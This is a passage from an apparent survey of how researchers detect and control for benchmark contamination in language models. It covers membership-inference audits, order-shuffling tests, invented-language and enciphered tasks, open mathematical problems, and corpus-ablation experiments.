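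Shihab and colleagues had this problem themselves in one experiment, where the seen and unseen texts came from different corpora and a blind classifier separated them with an AUC of about 0.95. When they instead split a single corpus at random and trained models on one half, the blind classifier's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54, about chance.

The same doubt applies to a well-known finding about copyrighted books. Shi and colleagues used Min-K% to test whether GPT-3 had trained on 100 books from Books3, a collection within the Pile. They set the threshold using excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023. The method flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90 of the 100 books under test, which they took as strong evidence that those books were in the training data. But the unseen books used to set the threshold were all newer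 than the books under test, so a score that partly tracked a book's age would also have raised the number of flagged excerpts. GPT-3 may well have trained on these books, but the experiment cannot separate that explanation from the difference in age.

### Testing a whole benchmark by its order

An auditor can check whether a model was trained on a benchmark without having to judge each question separately. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models if it combines the evidence from many documents. Averaging over 500 texts makes the random variation in a score about 22 times smaller (the square root of 500), which can reveal a difference too small to see in one text. Averaging does not remove a systematic difference between the benchmark and the comparison texts, however, so adding more texts only makes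 the auditor more certain of a difference that may have nothing to do with training.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) avoids this problem by comparing a benchmark with reordered copies of itself. Public benchmarks are files that list questions in a fixed, often arbitrary order. A model that trained on the file may have partly memorized which question follows which, and so assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. If the order is arbitrary, there is no reason to expect this from a model that never trained on the file.

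The auditor joins the questions into one long text, has the model compute its probability, and repeats this with the questions shuffled. If b of n shuffled versions turn out more probable than the published one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

With 99 shuffles and b = 0, p is 0.01. For a model that has not seen the file, the published order is one of 100 random orders, so it has a 1% chance of ranking first. An auditor who reports contamination when p is at most 0.01 will therefore flag such a model at most 1% of the time, whatever the model and the subject of the benchmark.

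With n shuffles, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n+1), so very strong evidence would take very many shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into stretches, usually 50. They compare the published order of each stretch with the average of its shuffled versions, then use a t-test to check whether the differences average above zero. This can give much smaller p-values from the same amount of computation, but its false-positive rate is exact only in the limit of large samples.

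They checked the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions each. The method detected all seven sets that appeared in the corpus ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies.

They then tested several public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. They considered this borderline because they had tested so many combinations of models and benchmarks.

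The guarantee holds only if the questions are in arbitrary order, and in a published benchmark they may not be. The benchmark MMLU consists of 57 files of exam questions, one for each subject. The test flagged 14 of these files in GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or in BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical articles. Neither model could have seen the files, so the questions in those 14 were probably not in random order. An auditor without such control models might have reported 14 cases of contamination. Oren and colleagues ask the makers of benchmarks to shuffle the questions before publication and to say so.

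A negative result covers only one kind of exposure, a copy of the whole file in its original order. The test would miss the semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data, and it would also miss a shuffled copy. Despite the "black box" in the title, the method also needs token probabilities, which commercial providers increasingly withhold.

### The smallest share an audit can detect

A corpus may contain some questions of a benchmark and not others. Shihab and colleagues worked out how large the exposed share must be before an audit is likely to notice it. They call this share α. The auditor measures something about the model's response to each question, such as its surprise. For clean questions the measurement follows a distribution P₀, and for seen questions it follows P₁. A question drawn at random from the benchmark then follows a mixture of the two:

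$$Q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,P_0 + \alpha\,P_1$$

What matters is how far apart the two groups lie. The efficacy e of a score is the difference between the averages of seen and clean questions, divided by the standard deviation σ among the clean ones:

$$e = \frac{|\text{average for seen} - \text{average for clean}|}{\sigma}$$

If a share α of the questions is exposed, the benchmark average moves by αeσ. With m questions, chance alone moves that average by about σ/√m, so the shift from exposure is αe√m times the typical chance variation.

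To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor reports contamination only if the average is at least 1.645 of these units away from the clean value. To catch real contamination 80% of the time, the expected shift must be about another 0.84 units larger, which makes 2.486 in total. Setting αe√m equal to 2.486 gives the smallest share that the audit can reliably detect:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

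Consider a benchmark with 500 questions and a score with an efficacy of 0.3. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of 0.58, close to what Min-K% achieved on the Stack Exchange posts. The smallest detectable share is

$$\frac{2.486}{0.3 \times \sqrt{500}} \approx 0.37$$

The corpus would have to contain 185 of the 500 questions for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting them. If the corpus contained only 25 of them (5%), the same approximation puts the chance of detection at about 10%, compared with a false positive rate of 5% on an entirely clean benchmark. An 80% chance of detecting a 5% share would require a benchmark of (2.486 / (0.05 × 0.3))², or about 27,500, questions, and few benchmarks are that large.

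The smallest detectable share falls quickly as the score improves, but slowly as the benchmark grows:

| Efficacy | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | not detectable | not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

"Not detectable" means that the audit would probably miss the contamination even if the model had seen every question.

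A better score can raise the efficacy, but only up to a limit that depends on how differently the model responds to seen and clean questions. Shihab and colleagues call this limit separability, ρ. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as seen questions produce responses that would be rare for clean ones:

$$\rho^2 = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{P_1(Y)}{P_0(Y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

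Here Y is the measured response, and the average is over clean questions. Any test with a 5% rate of false alarms detects contamination with a probability of at most

$$0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2\rho^2)^m - 1}$$

If the separability in the example is also 0.3, the best possible test on 500 questions would detect a 5% share at most 22% of the time. If the separability is zero, the exposure has not changed anything the auditor can measure, so more questions will not help.

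### How well the formula holds up

The separability depends on the kind of exposure. To measure this, Shihab and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-160M, further on questions from SQuAD, a reading test, in four different forms. The training data contained four copies of each item. The researchers compared the model's surprise at these questions with its surprise at others from the same test, and subtracted the difference they found in an otherwise identical run without the questions. What remained, in standard deviations, was:

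| What the model trained on | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| Questions with answers, word for word | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased questions with answers | 0.70 |
| Questions with the words shuffled | 0.44 |
| Answers or explanations alone | −0.01 |

The last row matters most for benchmarks, because a model that has seen only the answers may still score higher. An audit based on the probability the model assigns to the questions would have found nothing. The other differences are probably larger than in an ordinary pretrained model, since the copies came at the very end of training. The comparison between rows is rough, because only 138 of the 200 questions had a usable paraphrase.

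The researchers warn that their formula is unreliable when it prescribes a small number of items. They tested it on nine combinations of a small model and a corpus, all with an exposed share of 20%. For an 80% chance of detection, the formula prescribed between 14 and 72 items, but audits of that size detected the exposure between 1% and 74% of the time. Most needed about one and a half to two times as many items. This is probably because the formula treats averages as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for a few dozen items. The researchers recommend simulating the planned test on known seen and clean texts instead. This gave detection rates of 79–92%, and in one case the simulation correctly indicated that the score would not work.

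This error should be smaller for large samples, such as the 27,500 questions in the example, but the experiments did not include samples that large. The table is best used as an order-of-magnitude guide.

Measuring an audit's efficacy is a bigger obstacle for outsiders. The auditor needs some questions that the model has certainly seen and similar ones that it has certainly not. The developer of a closed model could supply them, but an outsider usually has neither. When an outside audit finds nothing, the auditor therefore usually cannot say what share of the seen questions it would have detected.

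### An audit that needs only the model's text

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, try to audit models that return only text. They give a model the first part of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly. Then they repeat the query, first showing the model the openings of three similar documents from the same dataset. If the dataset is new to the model, these extra texts show what such documents look like and tend to correct wrong predictions. If the model has trained on the dataset, it gains little from them, and they may disrupt a continuation it has memorized.

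The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse:

$$S = \frac{\text{right predictions that became wrong}}{\text{all predictions that became wrong or right}}$$

In a patent text from the Pile, the extra documents corrected two of the small model Pythia-410M's predictions and spoiled eleven, a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they corrected ten and spoiled one, a score of 0.09.

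Only about a tenth of positions change in either direction, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. In each document, Lau and colleagues choose up to 16 positions where the preceding words also occur in the added texts. A dataset of 100 documents then takes at most 3,200 queries.

They tested the method on 11 open base models with known training data. Here the AUC is the chance that a dataset from the corpus scores higher than one from outside it. It averaged 0.952, against 0.732 for the best earlier black-box method in the comparison. With a threshold chosen on the other models, the audit detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. For single documents, the AUC fell to 0.78.

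As in WikiMIA, the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data. Lau and colleagues trained a blind classifier on the same texts, and it reached 0.718 without querying any model. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found none of the seen datasets, while the audit found 89%. The difference in date can therefore explain some of the separation, but probably not most.

To remove the difference, they took 16 collections that were newer than the Pile and fine-tuned 14 models on randomly chosen subsets of them. Chance alone now decided which collections a model had seen. The ranking of the methods changed considerably:

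| Method | Pretrained models, later-dated controls | Fine-tuned models, random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' audit | 0.952 | 0.858 |
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| Average surprise | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Surprise relative to compressed length | 0.759 | 0.550 |

The methods based on surprise improved because the models had just trained on a small amount of text, which is much easier to detect than text from pretraining. The method in the last row fell almost to chance, so its earlier success probably came in part from differences between the datasets. The new audit's score also fell, although the recent training should have made detection easier. The two experiments used different models and texts, so we can't tell from this drop how much of the 0.952 was due to dates.

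A smaller experiment shows more directly that the score can follow exposure. A blind classifier can perfectly separate the word problems of GSM8K from the Python exercises of MBPP, but the audit could not tell them apart when Pythia-410M had trained on neither or on both, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53. When the model had trained on only one, the audit identified it with an AUC of about 0.95, whichever one it was. However, the model had trained on the data four times, more exposure than a benchmark usually gets in pretraining.

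### Commercial models

Lau and colleagues then spent at most $133 to audit five commercial models, among them Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The audit requires a model to continue a document from exactly where the text stops. To make an assistant do this, they used prefill, a feature that lets the user write the beginning of the assistant's reply.

The method did not work with the two Claude models. Without the added documents, about 93% of their replies were comments or answers in an assistant's usual style, and the correct next token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Opus 4.5 still scored 1.00, the highest possible value, on a set of mathematics problems, but this came from three changed predictions in a single document. The researchers do not count any of the Claude scores as evidence of contamination.

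The two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did continue the documents, but their scores did not separate older texts from new ones. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.42 on Wikipedia articles, which developers commonly include in training, and 0.48 on Reddit posts from 2026, which are newer than the model. None of the five models scored higher on MMLU, one of the most widely copied benchmarks, than on the 2026 controls.

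This is probably because these models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that the added documents change very little, and the score then depends on a few positions. If so, the method will become less sensitive as models improve. Some providers have also withdrawn prefill for their newer models, so an auditor could not repeat the procedure on those models without changing it.

### What "no evidence of contamination" means

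The most direct way to check such audits is to run them on models whose training data are known and count the correct verdicts. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) did this with 25 models in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, and 201 of 335 evaluations (60%) were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference, which combines many membership scores into one statistical test, falsely reported contamination when the benchmark and the comparison texts differed in kind. Typical benchmarks were too small for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, a related test. CoDeC roughly indicated where a dataset came from but could not confirm whether a model had seen a particular part of a benchmark. This is compatible with its high AUC in the black-box study, because there it only had to distinguish whole collections from each other. Only a benchmark's test questions matter for contamination, and they usually look like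 its training questions.

A negative result can be informative if the auditor knows what the test can detect. Oren and colleagues had used their own models to establish how many copies their test needs, so they could conclude that the public models had probably not seen most of the benchmarks as complete files more than two to ten times. This doesn't rule out that the models had seen single copies, scattered questions or paraphrases.

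The size of the exposed share is much harder to show. Shihab and colleagues devised a statistical certificate that gives a minimum for this share. It is wrong at most 5% of the time and requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions. On audits of 512 items, of which a known share was exposed, the certified minimum was zero every time, which gives no reassurance because a minimum of zero is always true. Certifying a share of 10–20% would require groups of roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items.

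The baker's problem might belong to a benchmark of 500 questions, 100 of which are in a model's corpus with their answers. If the model would otherwise have solved half of those 100 and now recalls them all, its score is ten percentage points too high. An audit with an efficacy of 0.3 would miss the contamination about six times out of ten, and in those cases the auditor would truthfully report finding no evidence of it.

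## Making the test new instead of the corpus: invented languages, disguised problems and open questions

Outsiders who cannot determine what a model has seen can still test it on questions that were not in its training data. They do not need access to the corpus, but they do need a good argument that it did not contain the answers. The simplest argument is that the questions date from after training ended. Other testers invent their material, disguise existing material so that a model will not recognise it, or choose problems that nobody has solved.

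### Questions newer than the model

If a teacher makes up the baker's problem the day after a model's training ends, the corpus cannot contain a copy, translation or paraphrase of her text. But it may well contain the older problem about pupils at their tables, which has the same solution. Most of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found for programming-contest problems were of this kind, and such texts can easily predate the contest.

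The relevant cutoff is the date of the latest training data of any kind, including post-training data, which may be newer than the pretraining data. If the model can search the web, the tester also has to block that access.

A question about an event after the training cutoff is a different kind of test. No training text contains the answer, so the model can't know it. The question tests forecasting, or reading comprehension if the tester puts the facts in the prompt.

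Testers can also compare scores on questions from before and after the cutoff, much as Li and Flanigan did with whole datasets. A lower score on the newer questions suggests that the older ones are contaminated, unless the newer ones are harder.

### Rules for languages that nobody speaks

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) at the University of Vermont made up rules for fictional languages to test the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together. They therefore chose tasks in which the correct answer looks very unlike ordinary text. The prompts explained the rules in English and gave no examples of correct output. GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base model Llama 3 and Qwen3 (with reasoning on and off) each made 50 attempts at every task.

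One set of tasks dealt with a simple objection, that strange letters in a prompt may lead a model to produce strange letters whether or not it follows the instructions. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for an English story but included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the stories, after the researchers had removed surrounding comments:

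| Model | English story | English story, rare pairs in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

Seeing the pairs had a small effect, and being told to use them had a very large one. The exception was Llama 3, whose stories in the "new language" contained hardly any rare pairs. Their number did not differ reliably from that in the second condition.

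The hardest task was to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into digits and punctuation, following about 17 instructions. A 3 stands for a pronoun, 7 for a father, 8 for a cat and 9 for the verb "to be". Adding a 5 makes a person female or a verb past tense. Possession is a 4 after a pronoun and a 6 after a noun, an exclamation mark means a happy feeling, and 0 replaces the space. The first sentence then works out as follows:

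| Her | mother's | cat | was happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 354 | 756 | 8 | 95! |

Joining the parts with zeros gives `354075608095!`. With reasoning on, Qwen3 sometimes exactly matched the researchers' answer keys for the translation tasks. On this task, its median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that both answers contain the same short runs of characters. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0.

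An exact match is strong evidence here, because nobody would guess such a string by chance. Zimmerman and colleagues also count a model as partly successful if its answers are closer to the key than random strings are. That standard is weak for their other translation task, because the answer reuses pieces of the prompt and a model could meet the standard by copying them.

### Looking for the invented rules in real corpora

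The researchers used infini-gram to search eight public corpora, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens, for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. The only one they found was a paraphrase of the rule about zero and the space, which appeared at most four times in any corpus. The matching documents they looked at were about embroidery patterns and e-mail links.

They also checked whether the corpora's word statistics would predict the answers. The software takes the longest ending of a prompt that occurs in a corpus and finds the token that most often follows it there. For 11 of 12 versions of the two translation prompts, this token appeared nowhere in the rest of the correct answer. For the twelfth, it appeared there, but not at the start.

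Zimmerman and colleagues say that such checks cannot prove the rules were absent from training. OLMo 2, the only tested model with a public corpus, made no measurable progress on the digit task. Qwen3 got the best results on that task, but outsiders cannot search its corpus. The rules may also have leaked, because the team developed them by trying them out on ChatGPT, which weeks later seemed to recall fragments of one. The team thinks it very unlikely that the rules reached the tested models this way, but cannot rule it out.

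This kind of task was not new, even if the rules were. A search for "conlang" or "constructed language" found about 421,000 matches in the OLMo 2 corpus, so a model could have learned a great deal about how invented languages work. The experiment is good evidence that some models can apply a new combination of rules, but it cannot show whether they could have worked out the rules themselves, because the prompt stated all of them.

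### Disguising a real language

*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026) tests whether models can infer grammatical rules from examples. Models received sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and answered questions about its grammar. In Hausa, for example, "three months" is *watanni uku*, literally "months three", so a model could infer that the number follows the noun. The correct answers came from Grambank, a database of grammatical features compiled by linguists. The main test had 4,084 questions about 195 languages.

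Leaving out a language's name did not hide its identity from the three models, which could name between 59% and 80% of the languages from 16 sentence pairs. With up to 128 pairs, removing or shuffling the translations changed the accuracy of the two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, by at most 0.6 points. If they had worked out the grammar by comparing sentences with translations, shuffling should have lowered their accuracy much more.

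The models' explanations gave little sign of this. With shuffled translations, Gemma 4 cited the Mískito words *niks munia*, which came from a recipe, as a translation of "issues". It still answered the grammar question correctly.

To prevent recognition, the researchers enciphered the text by replacing its letters. Shuffling letters within a language's own alphabet was not enough, because 87% of the languages in Latin script have a unique set of accented or special letters. Anyone who sees ą, ć, ę and ł together can guess Polish, and Qwen3.6 still named three to nine languages per run. The final cipher replaces the base letter and the accent separately, drawing on letters from all the languages, so that á might become è. Vowels remain vowels, which keeps the text plausible as a language. With 16 sentence pairs, the models named these shares of the 127 languages to which the cipher applies:

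| Model | Ordinary spelling | Enciphered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 64% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 58% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 3.9% |

Once the open models could no longer recognise the language, they did use the translations. With 128 pairs, shuffling now lowered Gemma 4's score by 5.3 points and Qwen3.6's by 6.1 points. A further experiment suggests that the models were not reasoning from the examples, despite these drops.

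The researchers replaced the English translations with translations into 14 other languages, and the answers shifted towards the grammar of whichever language the translations were in. Japanese, for example, puts the verb last. With Japanese translations, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of the languages that are not verb-last as verb-last, compared with 15% when it had no translations. English has the same feature as the target language in 62% of the questions, so a model that copies English grammar will often be right, even though the cipher removed another shortcut.

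### Less recall or a harder task

A model may score lower on disguised problems because it can no longer recall the answers, or because the disguise makes the problems harder. Enciphered text, for example, takes about 1.3 times as many tokens as the original.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two open models on 24 languages that none of the three models could identify, using ordinary spelling instead of the cipher. Neither model beat the 74.8% accuracy that comes from always choosing the most common answer in Grambank. The cipher cannot explain this failure, though part of it may come from the questions, which covered every feature in the database. The sentences may not have contained the evidence for some of those features.

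An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can recognise a certain kind of scientific advance. A small open model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. Three cases came from the history of science, and two were constructed for comparison. The model saw each case 12 times with the names shown and 12 times with every name replaced. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

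| Case | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The paper concludes that on these cases the model behaves as though it were recalling rather than judging. The constructed cases make this hard to accept. The model cannot have read their history, yet they account for the largest fall. One can estimate the effect of recall by comparing the two groups:

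$$\text{effect of recall} \approx \text{fall on familiar cases} - \text{fall on new cases}$$

The average fell by 25 points on the three historical cases and by 58 points on the constructed ones, so the estimated amount of recall is −33 points, which makes no sense. Hiding the names probably made the cases harder to follow, or even misleading, since the model then did worse than guessing on the constructed ones. The disguise also failed completely for relativity, because the factor $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. With only five cases, the gap between 87% and 48% is weak evidence of how much the model relied on memory.

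Familiar material can also make new rules harder for a model to use. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Dong Zhang described imaginary worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed instead of an acceleration. To pass, a model had to infer the laws, put them in usable form and predict what would happen in new situations.

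The models passed six of 15 runs in this world, six of 15 in one that followed Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in "Decay World", which changes the laws in four areas of physics. In Decay World they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often the wrong amount, because they reverted to standard physics.

Exposure can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. A model's success is especially convincing when its training favours a different answer. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be able to reason from new rules when familiar ones do not compete with them. The invented-language tasks have the same limitation because they also work against familiar patterns.

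### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem needs no disguise, since no text contains its solution. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's model Claude in November 2026. It concerns the zeta function, which connects the whole numbers with the primes:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

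The formula holds for complex numbers s with a real part greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function to other values in a standard way. The hypothesis states that every zero of the function with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the primes follow their expected distribution.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The next day, two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

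The training data almost certainly contained no earlier version of this proof. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years and would very likely have noticed an existing one. Even without searching the training data, we can therefore rule out that the model recalled a finished solution. This also rules out the strong claim that models can only repeat solutions they have read.

It is much less clear how far the proof goes beyond the training data. Mathematicians had published a great deal about possible approaches. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, outlines a possible proof strategy and describes a method that approximates the first 50 zeros using only the primes below 13. The most accurate approximation is off by about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. It is unknown whether Claude was trained on this survey or used its approach.

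On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a major partial result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that no zero has a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", so in his judgement the earlier result had left most of the difficulty unsolved.

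The October result could have contributed to the proof even if it was not in the training data. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for six weeks, and they finished in mid-November. They would have started around the time of OpenAI's announcement, so Alpöge could have included the result's ideas in a prompt.

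The mathematician supplied some of the ideas. In the statement that Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes at length, he says he had set them on "combining two quite different ideas present in a toy setting". Claude far outpaced him only after he had also guided the work to the right analogous situation. The proof therefore shows what a specialist and a model can do together, and is weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

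Someone could in principle go through the proof and look for each idea in the earlier literature. But an early attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*. Even finding an idea in the literature would not show that it was in Claude's training data.

A little-known problem listed as open may already have been solved in an obscure paper. The tester has to search the literature first, and may still miss a solution that uses different terminology. An overlooked solution is unlikely for a problem that many experts have studied, such as the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. An OpenAI model found a counterexample in 2026, and Dong Zhang notes that nine outside mathematicians helped to verify it.

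Open problems are also poorly suited to measuring a model's ability. A model's failure is weak evidence about its ability when every human has failed too. Successes alone do not give a success rate, because developers may not report how many problems their models tried and failed to solve.

### Why new tests have to be replaced

Each new test needs its own check for older duplicates and for clues that remain after the problem is disguised. The search for strings from the Vermont languages does not show whether another set of rules is new, and the cipher for Latin letters does not work for languages in other scripts.

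Publication weakens the argument that later models haven't seen the material. The paper on invented languages prints its rules and the answers to its translation tasks, so future corpora may include both. Zimmerman and colleagues expect that new rules of the same kind would be easy to write. A tester can also change a cipher's key with almost no effort, though the grammar questions and their answers stay the same. An open problem can't be replaced in this way. Once a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is published, a later model that proves it may have learned the proof from its training data.

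A new test also cannot show how a model acquired the ability it measures. Qwen3 did far better than Llama 3 on the digit task, but the two models differ in corpus, size and post-training, and the Vermont team did not choose them for a controlled comparison. Finding out whether a particular kind of text made the difference would require a controlled corpus.

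## Adding or removing one kind of text

The narrowest way to control a corpus is to take an ordinary one and change a single thing in it. Researchers train one model on the corpus as it is and another on the changed version, and keep the model's design and the amount of training the same. If Y is some measure of what a model can do, the effect of the change is

$$\tau = Y_{\text{changed}} - Y_{\text{unchanged}}$$

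Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing what else the corpus contains, because the rest of the training text is the same for both models. Two training runs also differ by chance, for example in the random starting values of the parameters, so researchers either give both models the same starting values or average over several runs.

When researchers remove one kind of text from a corpus, they have to replace it with other text, because a model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone. The choice of replacement can also affect the result.

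### Translation pairs in PaLM's corpus

Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, could translate between English and dozens of other languages, although its developers had not deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) investigated whether PaLM had learned from translations that happened to be in its 780-billion-token corpus.

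The researchers ran software that labels the language of every token, and marked each stretch of text that contained both English and another language. A stretch was a document or part of one, up to 2,048 tokens long. About 1.4% of the stretches were bilingual, but many of these did not contain translations. In a sample of 100 English–French stretches, 55 had no translation and instead contained text such as a bibliography with French titles or two unrelated passages from the same web page. The researchers therefore used an embedding model that works across languages to find pairs of sentences with the same meaning.

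The search found more than 30 million translation pairs in 44 languages, spread over 0.34% of the stretches. This is a minimum, because the search covered only whole sentences and only pairs that included English. A small translation system trained only on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, close to the 38.1 scored by one trained on as many pairs from a standard collection. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

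To find out whether the pairs mattered, Briakou and her co-authors trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a sample of about 105 billion tokens from PaLM's corpus. Translations made up 0.5% of it. They removed text in steps and filled each gap with the next most similar kind. Other bilingual text replaced the translations, then text in single foreign languages replaced everything bilingual, and finally English replaced all the rest. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English:

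| Model | Examples in the prompt | Full sample | No translations | No bilingual text | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 8 billion | None | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 |
| 1 billion | Five | 14.8 | 8.9 | | |
| 8 billion | Five | 30.4 | 27.4 | | |

(The paper prints identical five-example scores for the last two conditions in every language group, probably by mistake, so those cells are blank.)

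Removing this text, which was half a percent of the corpus, cut the small model's score by more than half when the prompt had no examples. The larger model lost only 1.8 points, or 3.0 points with five examples in the prompt. It could evidently learn most of what it needed from other text. The larger model trained only on text labelled English still scored 17.3, though it could translate only from languages in Latin script. The software had probably labelled some French and German text as English, and these languages also share many words with English.

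The results suggest that PaLM itself, almost 70 times the size of the larger test model, depended even less on the translation pairs, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger test model was also probably undertrained, because it was trained on no more text than the smaller one. The 1.8-point loss came from replacing translations with other bilingual text, and replacing them with ordinary English text might have caused a larger loss.

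*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the effects of different kinds of bilingual text more clearly by restoring one kind at a time. Removing all bilingual text lowered the average score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with parallel translations, which made up 10–17% of the bilingual text, raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the text that switches between languages, which made up 72%, raised it to 12.4.

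Some of this loss came from models failing to answer in the requested language, rather than from weaker translation skill. When asked to translate into German, models trained without the parallel documents answered in German less than half the time, while a model trained with them did so almost 90% of the time. The models trained without them also produced worse translations when they did answer in German.

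### A phrase with no examples

Software cannot find every translation in a web corpus, so some direct examples probably survived in these experiments. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) chose a corpus of only 100 million tokens and a construction for which they could find almost every example. The construction, as in "a beautiful five days", consists of an article, an adjective, a numeral and a plural noun. It is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. The corpus contained 2,448 examples in 11.5 million utterances, or about 0.02%.

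They deleted these examples and repeated other text so that the model still trained on the same number of tokens. Their test had 2,027 sentences with the construction. People had rated all of these sentences as clearly acceptable, and none used a phrase from the corpus. Each sentence had four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model passed an item only if it scored the correct version above all four faulty ones.

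Raw probabilities would favour versions made of common words, so the score compares the model's probability for a phrase C with the probability one would expect from the frequencies of its words alone:

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{p_{\text{word frequency}}(C)}$$

Here |C| is the length of the phrase. Four coin tosses would pass an item with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

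Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models trained without examples of the construction passed 47%. The examples helped, but the models learned much of the construction from other text. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words passed none of the items even with the full corpus, so the result does not come from memorized word sequences.

The search may have missed some examples. In a hand-checked sample it found 17 of 18, a rate that would leave roughly 140 in the corpus. To test whether the missed examples could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the original examples with phrases in a wrong order, such as "a five beautiful days". If a few hundred examples were enough to teach a construction, the models should have started to accept the wrong order, but their scores hardly changed.

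In another run, the researchers changed the word order of every example to "five beautiful a days". The resulting model passed 43% of the items for the correct order, which it had never seen. Models trained on the wrong order passed only 37% of the items for the wrong order, so the rest of the corpus clearly favoured the correct one.

To find out which texts were responsible, the researchers removed further material from the corpus without examples:

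| Also removed | Example | Instances | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sequence after "the" and similar words | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
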